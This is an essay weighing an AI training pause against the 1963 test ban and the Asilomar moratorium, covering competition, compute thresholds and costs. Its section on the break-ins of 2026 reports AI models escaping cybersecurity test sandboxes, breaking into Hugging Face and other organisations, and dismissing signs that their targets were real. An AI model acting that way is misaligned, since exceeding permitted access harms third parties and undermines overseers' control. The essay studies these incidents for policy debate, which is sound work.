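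The two readings are compatible, because pressure strong enough to prevent a long voluntary pause is also a good reason to want a compulsory one. Unlike the biologists, who had hoped to keep legislators out, the AI companies asked the government for help and were refused.

### The charge that a pause serves incumbents

A company may also want regulation because it would hurt competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of this and argues that someone with so much invested in AI should not dominate the debate about regulating it. Large companies can usually pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. Some bills therefore exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

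Amodei's own essay gives the critics some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is meant to reassure companies that they can afford to stop, but an agreement that keeps every leader's advantage also keeps its challengers behind. With the lower spending Luria describes, a joint slowdown could therefore raise the profits of the companies that arrange it. Such agreements are suspect under competition law for that reason.

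Other investors feared the opposite. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought that Meta, software companies and other developers would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down and that Z.AI, one of its leading developers, had just raised another $5 billion.

Which of these happens depends on where the limit is set as well as on whom it binds. If it is below the best existing models, as in MIRI's draft treaty, newcomers cannot legally build anything as large, so the leaders keep their advantage. If it is level with the best existing models, followers can catch up but cannot overtake. A government worried about the incumbents' advantage could choose the second kind of limit, or make the leaders share their safety tools and give smaller companies access to their models during the pause. The drawback of either choice is that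 more companies would be close to the frontier when the pause ended.

A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of those who make it. The 1963 test ban suited the existing nuclear powers, as China complained, but it also reduced fallout for everyone.

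## General-purpose technology and the problem of defining what stops

When three nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, hardly anyone outside the weapons programmes lost anything they wanted. The public would lose more from a halt to large AI training runs. A single run produces a model that may summarise medical research, write software and help somebody plan an attack, and no separate part of the run produces the ability to help with attacks. Critics therefore object that the precedents stopped something narrow, either explosions with one main purpose or a short list of experiments, while a pause on AI would stop useful capabilities along with harmful ones.

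The objection is a fair description of AI but oversimplifies the precedents. Gene splicing was also a general-purpose technique, and governments spent about thirty years trying to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Biologists and diplomats each had to choose a property that would define what to restrict, and the two groups chose different properties.

### Sorting experiments by their ingredients

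The biologists could separate dangerous experiments from useful ones because much of the danger depended on which DNA a researcher put into which organism, and the researcher knew both in advance. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the Berg letter, used this to define the two types of experiment it asked scientists to defer. Type 1 covered experiments with genes for toxins and antibiotic resistance, but exempted plasmids whose combination of resistance genes already existed in nature. Type 2 covered experiments with DNA from animal viruses.

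After the conference, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, extended the same method to nearly the whole field. They ranked experiments mainly by the source of the DNA and attached precautions to each rank:

| Level | Typical experiment | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
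| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, or putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work whose products could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

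The NIH guidelines of 1976 turned these into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with a separate scale for the weakened bacteria.

Some experiments did not fit the method well because researchers often cut up an animal's entire DNA and put random fragments into bacteria without knowing which genes they had transferred. Berg and colleagues called the risks of these experiments the hardest to assess. They placed DNA from mammals and birds one containment level above DNA from cold-blooded animals because warm-blooded DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Once a researcher had fully characterised a fragment, work on it could move to a lower level.

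A newly trained AI model is more like a random fragment of DNA than a chosen gene, because its developer does not know everything it can do. Applying the 1975 rule to AI would mean keeping a new model in a secure facility until tests had shown what it could do. Those tests would have to be good enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Biologists could come close to that by sequencing a short piece of DNA, but AI developers do not yet have a comparable test for a whole model.

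Developers can also try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but the genetic model Evo 2 showed how easily a user can add it back.

### Digging with nuclear explosives

Nuclear explosions move a great deal of earth cheaply, and in the late 1950s the United States started Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for them, such as cutting canals, excavating harbours and releasing natural gas from rock. In the Sedan test of July 1962, a 104-kiloton device in Nevada displaced about 11 million tonnes of earth and left a crater about 100 metres deep. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. It used them to create a reservoir and underground storage chambers, put out gas-well fires and map the Earth's crust.

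A nuclear explosive built to dig a harbour is hard to distinguish from a weapon, and its designers may learn much the same things from detonating it. India demonstrated the difficulty in May 1974, when it called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 applied regardless of purpose, forbidding weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space and under water. An earlier American draft had made an exception for peaceful explosions, but the negotiators dropped it. The treaty also forbade underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. This made large excavation projects very difficult, including the second canal that American planners had hoped to blast across Central America.

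The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 distinguished explosions by purpose. Its 150-kiloton cap applied only to weapon tests, and it left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. Without that agreement, a government could have evaded the cap by testing a 500-kiloton warhead and declaring it a peaceful explosion.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two governments signed in May 1976, closed the loophole by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion. Either government could set off a group of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could measure each one separately and send observers. Testing a new explosive for civilian use counted as a weapon test and had to take place at a weapon test site.

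The 1976 treaty is the closest nuclear parallel to a compute threshold. Its negotiators could not separate the peaceful and military uses of nuclear explosives, so they limited the size of the explosives regardless of their stated purpose. Nuclear history therefore does not support the claim that governments can restrict a technology only if it has a single use. The restriction was tolerable because the civilian uses were worth little. Plowshare's gas wells produced gas too radioactive to sell, and the programme ended in 1977. When China tried to protect peaceful explosions in the negotiations of the 1990s, it won only a clause allowing a later conference to reconsider them by consensus.

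### The published criticism

Most published critics compare AI with nuclear weapons or nuclear power and say little about test explosions. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue most clearly that peaceful and harmful uses of AI can't be separated the way they can in nuclear technology. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy on terms meant to keep them from doing either. But they write that "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems." For example, a model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

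The claim that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose overstates how clear the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. France has extracted plutonium for decades to make reactor fuel. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and there is no comparable number for how peaceful an AI model is.

Other critics put more emphasis on AI's many uses. In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda say that apart from "ill-fated and short-lived" attempts to use them for construction, nuclear weapons serve only to destroy or threaten destruction, whereas AI's uses range from social media to medical diagnosis. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because companies increasingly design it for mass use. McNamara (2024) argues in *Nuclear arms control policies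 and safety in artificial intelligence* that this breadth also complicates diplomacy, since governments would first have to agree which of many dangers to address. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military uses but doubts that even this is likely soon.

The fullest version of this argument is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They add that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, there is no natural place to set a limit on AI, but the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had no natural basis either. A cap needs a number that the parties accept, although one without a physical basis is easier to challenge later.

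Hatz also attributes the general-purpose point to a 2023 article by Sepasspour. Hatz lists Ian Stewart among the same critics, but Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) argues instead that nobody has yet established a credible path from AI to the destruction of the world, and that states will not act together until they agree on the threat.

Several of these critics want governments to regulate what people do with AI instead of how developers build it. Afina and Lewis propose a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. It could approve a model for hospitals and forbid it elsewhere, which a limit on training cannot do. But such rules mainly restrain people who obey them. Klyman and Piliero themselves say that anyone who can fine-tune a model, meaning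 train it a little further on new data, can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that little can prevent a model's spread after an open release.

If a model's uses cannot be separated once it exists, that is a reason to consider a ban crude, but also a reason to act before training. Klyman and Piliero accept part of this argument. They think governments can control computing power, and they suggest that states could notify one another before large training runs, as navies do before dangerous manoeuvres.

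### Limiting size and leaving the rest alone

Supporters of a pause reply that they want to stop the largest new training runs and leave everything else in use, not to separate good AI from bad. The Future of Life Institute described its 2023 request as "specific" and said it concerned "a very small pool of actors".

The treaty drafts differ in how much they exempt. MIRI's 2025 draft exempts existing models and small training runs, but Miotti's 2023 draft would withdraw existing models above its limit. A hospital that relied on one of those models would lose it, so the claim that a pause would leave existing uses alone holds only for MIRI's draft.

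Even in MIRI's version, a model's size is an imperfect guide to both its danger and its usefulness. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design chemical weapons. No compute threshold under discussion would have applied to that model. The researchers changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and in under six hours on a company server it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

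Some valuable scientific models, on the other hand, are large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its makers win a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, well below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each of which counts as a token:

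6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Evo 2 took more than twice the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's ceiling would allow. Researchers can use the model to predict which mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are likely to be harmful. Under the ceiling they could keep using it, but nobody could train a successor of the same size.

An agreement could exempt whole fields, most obviously medicine, but this would bring back the loophole of 1974. A company could label a general model as medical research, and even a genuine biology model may be useful to someone designing a pathogen. Following the 1976 approach, an agreement would exempt nobody from the size limit and require observers for anything larger that the parties allowed. That rule sacrificed almost nothing when applied to nuclear explosions, but with AI it would block some research that people badly want.

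### Belrose's argument about safety research

A pause might stop useful work, including research on making AI safe. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued this in 2023 and said a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. Researchers learn to control AI systems by trying a method, seeing how the system behaves and correcting the method. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already get to behave mostly as intended.

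Belrose offered the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Safety researchers then had nothing resembling a general AI system to study, so they relied on theory and small demonstrations, much of which Belrose judged useless or misleading. But the field was also tiny and poorly funded then, so the lack of models may not have been the main cause of the research's weakness.

Belrose also argued that safety research and work on making models more capable are almost inseparable. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kind people prefer, made language models less likely to produce abuse and far more useful. Because the same technique can serve both purposes, a rule that stopped progress in capability could also stop progress in safety.

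Belrose also worried about what would happen when the pause ended. The argument assumed that the pause would not cover chip design and that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. After ten years, the same sum would buy 16 times as much. Developers could then build much stronger models all at once, with little time to find out what was wrong with them. Belrose expected other damage, including secret laboratories, researchers leaving for countries without a pause, and companies exploiting loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

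The danger of a sudden jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. On these figures, chips would improve by about 15 per cent over six months. If training efficiency also tripled each year, as MIRI assumes, a developer could do about twice as much with the same money after the pause. A twofold jump would not have been unusual, since OpenAI had used at least thirty times as much computation for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The argument that a pause risks a sudden jump is much stronger for a pause of ten years.

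The complaint about weak models has lost force since 2023, because the agent break-outs of 2026 gave developers serious failures to study.

The biologists faced a version of the same problem. Their 1974 letter asked the NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards and to write guidelines, but the most direct way to test a forbidden combination was to make it. In the late 1970s a team led by the NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli*. They did this Type 2 experiment in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The bacteria proved far less dangerous to mice than the virus, which helped persuade the NIH to relax its rules. A pause on AI could similarly allow a few large runs, under outside supervision, to test safety methods.

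That would be harder to organise. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves new steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks an international body could hardly green-light new steps unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets with one another, whereas academic biologists expected to publish their methods anyway. Carlsmith still favours building the means to slow down, even if governments put off deciding how to approve new models. But they will have little time to decide if the halt is likely to be evaded or collapse.

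### Counting the delayed benefits

Berg's committee admitted that its request would mean "postponement or possibly abandonment" of some worthwhile experiments. Advocates of an AI pause owe the public a similar admission and an estimate of the benefits lost. That estimate should include only what the blocked models would have added during the delay, because a temporary halt postpones benefits and existing models continue to provide them. Critics sometimes count everything AI might do for medicine, which greatly overstates the loss.

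Suppose that a larger model has a one in ten chance of finding a malaria drug that would save 60,000 lives a year, and that nobody could find the drug without it. A six-month pause then costs, on average:

60,000 lives a year × 0.5 years × 0.1 = 3,000 lives

If researchers would have found the drug only three months later with existing models than with the larger one, the pause delays the drug by at most three months and causes at most 1,500 deaths. Clinical trials don't reduce the figure, because a drug found six months late also starts its trials six months late.

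The loss from a delay is also smaller when patients have a substitute. Human insulin, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, went on sale in 1982. Even if the moratorium had delayed it by the full seven months, most patients would have spent those months on insulin from pigs and cattle, which worked nearly as well. Someone with an untreatable disease has no such alternative, and a delayed cure may come too late for them.

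The same calculation has to include the harms that a pause delays or prevents. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 2.7 million saves about 3,000 lives on average. If a pause delayed a thousand drugs like the one in the example, it would have to lower that chance by one in 2,700 to make up for the lives lost, which is still small compared with the risk that many advocates of a pause have in mind. Afina and Lewis, who saw no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk, would weigh the delayed drugs against more ordinary harms, such as discrimination or failures in essential services, and a pause would look much less attractive. In Belrose's view there is no trade-off, because a pause would delay the drugs and also increase the danger.

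## Whether a pause needs a harm that has already happened

The more likely the danger from AI is, the longer a delay in its benefits is worth accepting, but critics say the danger is still mostly guesswork. They argue that people accepted earlier limits because the dangers were definite. Fallout from bomb tests had made people ill, and the biologists could name the virus that worried them. Ian Stewart makes a version of this objection when he says that states must first agree on the threat.

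The objection conflates three things: a harm that has already occurred, a specific mechanism, and a general fear. A specific mechanism is a chain of steps that could lead to harm, which other people can examine one by one. A general fear is the belief that a technology may turn out badly in some way nobody can yet describe in detail. Fallout from nuclear tests had already harmed people, while the biologists of 1974 could only describe a mechanism. In 2023 supporters of an AI pause relied mostly on general fear, but the events of 2026 have given them more to cite.

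### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the danger zone the American government had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, falsely told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the zone.

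Nehru proposed a halt to testing a month after the explosion. By the following year, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

Evidence of a less visible harm took longer to gather. The tests also produced strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed through cows into milk and settled in children's bones and teeth. From 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis worked with local universities to collect baby teeth and measure the strontium-90 in them. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as those born in 1950.

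The teeth proved that children had been exposed to fallout, but not that it had made them ill. No doctor could say which cases of leukaemia, if any, came from the tests, and Edward Teller was among the scientists who thought the risk very small. President Kennedy conceded in July 1963 that the number of victims might seem statistically small, but argued for the treaty anyway. So even in the precedent with the clearest harm, much of the public case relied on a mechanism by which fallout could cause illness and a disputed estimate of the risk.

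The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave governments another reason to act. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Although the war never happened, the near miss left both leaders wanting an agreement, and they reached one on a test ban about nine months later.

This history gives little support to the idea that a visible harm quickly produces restraint. More than nine years passed between Castle Bravo and the treaty, and governments carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. The harm also shaped the remedy, because people were alarmed about fallout and the treaty dealt with that while letting the arms race continue through underground tests. American officials had at first responded even more narrowly, by greatly enlarging the danger zone for later tests in the series. A larger zone might have protected the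 *Lucky Dragon*, but it did not protect children in St Louis from fallout in their milk.

### The tumour-virus conjecture

Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA when the Berg letter appeared in 1974. The biologists' worry was a conjecture that began with an experiment Berg had planned and then dropped. SV40, a monkey virus, causes tumours in hamsters. If a researcher put its DNA into *E. coli*, the bacteria would copy that DNA every time they divided. A laboratory worker might easily swallow some of the bacteria, because people still filled pipettes by mouth. The bacteria might then settle in the gut and release the viral DNA into nearby cells, some of which might become cancerous. The bacteria might also spread to other people.

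Berg told Grace that biologists had worried about an epidemic of cancer. Janet Mertz, the student who worked on the experiment, did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Scientists questioned nearly every step of this chain at the time. According to Grace's case study, Renato Dulbecco, a leading tumour virologist, thought that laboratory *E. coli* would lose out to the bacteria already in the gut and disappear, and that bacteria carrying extra DNA would disappear even faster. Bernard Davis of Harvard argued that gut bacteria must be picking up foreign DNA all the time, so any combination that could thrive would already be common. Accidental exposure also provided some evidence. Between 1955 and 1963, perhaps 10 to 30 million Americans received polio vaccine contaminated with live SV40, and early follow-up studies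 found no clear rise in cancer.

None of this let anyone calculate the risk. Berg recalled that the committee's members privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. So the biologists stopped because of a danger that most of those calling for the halt considered improbable. Grace points out that this was consistent, since a small chance of a large catastrophe can justify precautions. She adds that those who thought the risk was even smaller made the better prediction.

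Grace also asks whether the danger was concrete, since people often say that only concrete risks move anyone to act. The danger was improbable, hard to estimate and unprecedented. But the scenarios were specific, a scientist could have caused one with equipment already in the laboratory, and at least one potentially dangerous molecule existed. Grace concludes that scientists can take an improbable and unobserved danger fairly seriously, at least when it is immediate.

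In 2015 Grace thought the biggest difference between Asilomar and work on AI risk was how immediate the dangers were. Most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away, whereas David Baltimore told her that participants in the 1975 conference had spent little time on dangers more than five years off. The difference has since narrowed, because a pause in 2026 would apply to models that companies are already preparing to train.

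### What the 2023 letter could point to

The pause letter of March 2023 gave sceptics less to check than the Berg letter had. It warned of dangers ranging from propaganda to the loss of control of civilisation, but it cited no victims and described no chain of steps that could be checked as Dulbecco had checked the tumour-virus conjecture. It relied for the mechanisms on a footnote listing about a dozen works, which raised quite different concerns.

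Critics have treated the years since then as a test of the letter. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project observed that humans were still around, that unemployment was 4.3 per cent and that the last three job reports showed significant growth. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026, but a weaker one to the letter, which gave no dates, and to people who fear systems that do not exist yet. The Internet Governance Project also accepted that the ability of Anthropic's Claude models to find software flaws posed real security risks. In July 2026 the first widely noticed case of an AI model breaking into a target it had not been told to attack became public.

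### The break-ins of 2026

AI companies test how well new models can attack computer systems by giving them practice targets in a closed environment. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had got out of such an environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) summarises news reports that the attack went on for days and that OpenAI noticed it only after the FBI had learned of it.

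Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The two it had managed to contact had not noticed. In the most damaging case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The tests were meant to run without an internet connection, and the models were told in their instructions that they had none, but a configuration error had left one open.

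The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute responded with new limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

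In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended). In September it withdrew that judgment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had found on closer study that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It called the incidents serious and admitted that nothing in its testing before release had indicated misalignment this severe. But it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, and it did not consider this a new kind of misalignment. It gave the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as one reason to support pacing AI development.

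Grace found a similar pattern among the biologists. Berg, Watson and the conference organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. A company's first account of its own incident deserves some caution for the same reason. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, for an independent investigation.

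Anthropic also replayed its most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of similar conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real situations.

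| | Harm that had occurred | Specific mechanism | General fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Irradiated islanders and fishermen, one of whom died | Strontium-90 passing through milk into bones | Nuclear war |
| Berg letter, 1974 | None | Tumour-virus DNA in gut bacteria | Unpredictable new organisms |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None cited | Left to a footnote | Loss of control of civilisation |
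| AI, late 2026 | Break-ins at several organisations | Models pursuing a task recklessly and dismissing signs of harm | Loss of control over stronger models |

Opponents of a pause can therefore no longer say that nothing has happened. But the harm so far is small and supports only part of what advocates fear. Castle Bravo caused the kind of injury that the 1963 treaty was later meant to prevent, while the break-ins of 2026 are much less like the catastrophe that a pause is meant to prevent. They make it more plausible that a capable model will do harm while carrying out an ordinary task, even after its developer has trained it to behave safely. They are not evidence that a model would form its own long-term aims and resist being stopped, which many arguments about human extinction require.

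### Warning shot or carelessness

Several people who work on AI risk called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, meaning a limited harm that warns of a larger one. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK institute, told Kahn and Forlini that it was "a clear warning shot" about a problem that others had dismissed as science fiction. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, called it a wake-up call about losing control. Some experts had long expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that led to much stricter nuclear regulation.

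Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew the conclusion most favourable to a pause. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026), he took the attack as a warning "to not make them smarter", which he thought would probably require global cooperation.

Others think the attack shows only that OpenAI was careless. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack. She thinks suggesting that the models have intentions is convenient for OpenAI, because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* also blames careless use of unpredictable software and reports that OpenAI's staff were apparently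 unsurprised. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) warns that such hype steers regulators towards the wrong remedies.

These critics do not all oppose slowing down. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" because it unhelpfully treats software as human, but also reports that increasingly worried researchers want a slowdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents bound to happen in complicated, tightly connected systems.

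Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that the laboratories can be responsible for their models and still not fully control them. Castle Bravo supports this reply. It also involved human error, since the designers had underestimated their own bomb's yield by a factor of two and a half, and that made the test more alarming to the public. If experts can be that wrong about a device they built, people have reason to want fewer such experiments.

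The argument that carelessness caused the break-ins matters more for the choice of remedy. If poor isolation was the cause, companies can isolate their tests better without training fewer models. Anthropic and the UK institute have both taken steps toward better isolation. Like enlarging the danger zone in 1954, this is a sensible precaution that deals with the last accident. It is not enough on its own, because companies also release these models to customers, who give them access to real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also raises the question of whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared threshold of capability, since models from two companies were involved within a few weeks.

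An incident also does not become a warning just because it happens. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier cases that drew little response. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. This involved far more records than the incidents Anthropic found in its tests, but Anthropic never published a dedicated report on it. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that another model had got out of a test environment. The essay suggests that the July incidents attracted attention partly because the companies themselves said they mattered. The St Louis committee had similarly drawn attention to strontium-90 by collecting the teeth that revealed it.

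American politicians responded this time. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and the leaders of a House subcommittee summoned Sam Altman to a briefing. None of these demands included a halt to training.

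Hugging Face, the main victim, did not want a halt either. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said companies needed unrestricted open AI models to defend themselves, because American models had refused to help analyse the attack. The Japanese public, by contrast, had reacted to the *Lucky Dragon* incident by demanding an end to nuclear tests.

The companies' response was mixed. In the week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that some experts think the attack may have met a condition in OpenAI's own policies that required it to temporarily pause development of the models. The September calls for a slowdown followed what Ruwitch and Martínez describe as a string of such incidents. According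 to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), OpenAI paused training later that month, within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing several more incidents.

A condition written in advance, like the one in OpenAI's policies, could shorten the argument over what counts as a warning. Developers or governments would agree that a certain kind of incident requires a halt of a certain length. But the condition would be of little use if the company that had the incident also decided whether the condition had been met.

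### Watson's lesson from Asilomar

Some critics draw the opposite lesson from Asilomar. They argue that the biologists stopped because of a hazard that turned out not to exist, so people should not stop for hypothetical dangers. James Watson was the best-known advocate of this view. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), only Watson and Joshua Lederberg warned at the conference that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory. Two years after the conference, Watson called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush in the early 1960s to build shelters for a nuclear war that never came. In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, he advises scientists never to postpone clearly beneficial experiments "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified".

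The evidence about the hazard supports Watson's view. In 1978 Berg drafted but never published a revision of his letter, which noted that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm to people or the environment. By 2004 he could refer to hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. The precautions can't explain the absence of harm, because it continued after regulators dropped most of them.

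Watson recalled that the fear also delayed his experiments by a couple of years, much longer than the seven-month moratorium. Baltimore thinks that concern about engineered germs probably drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more promising as weapons.

Defenders of the halt reply that scientists learned all this only afterwards. Berg admitted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, "but we had no data as a basis for deciding". Many of those colleagues later said they should have known better. Grace found no strong argument for safety that the scientists of 1975 ought to have accepted, and no strong evidence that they came close to disaster. She tentatively sides with the majority, who thought the concern was worth acting on.

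A harmless outcome is weak evidence that a precaution was a mistake. Suppose a halt is justified whenever the chance of disaster is at least 10 per cent, and ten technologies each carry exactly that risk. On average, nine will prove harmless, and halting them will look like an overreaction even though it was justified in each case. Watson's comparison with fallout shelters has the same weakness, because nuclear war never came but very nearly did in October 1962.

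The reply leaves out one point in Watson's favour, which is that the biologists learned almost nothing about the hazard from the moratorium itself and were still guessing when they lifted it. The reassurance came from later experiments, done at first in secure laboratories. A few months without large AI training runs would be just as uninformative unless researchers used the time to study existing models.

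Watson also held that people can react rationally only to real risks, not hypothetical ones. Even that rule would now allow measures against AI models that break into computer systems. It would still rule out a pause meant to prevent human extinction. The rule is weakest in that case, because nobody would be left to act on the evidence.

In Grace's example, a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. Fallout was closer to the stomach ache, because each test added a little to the damage and contamination fell once the tests stopped. Governments could argue for nine years and still act, though the delay probably made some people ill. Break-ins by AI models are similar so far,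 since companies can repair their systems and learn from what happened. But if nobody could stop a model, a rule that requires a past harm would never permit a pause in time. The decision would have to depend on how convincing the proposed mechanism of harm is, as it did in 1974.
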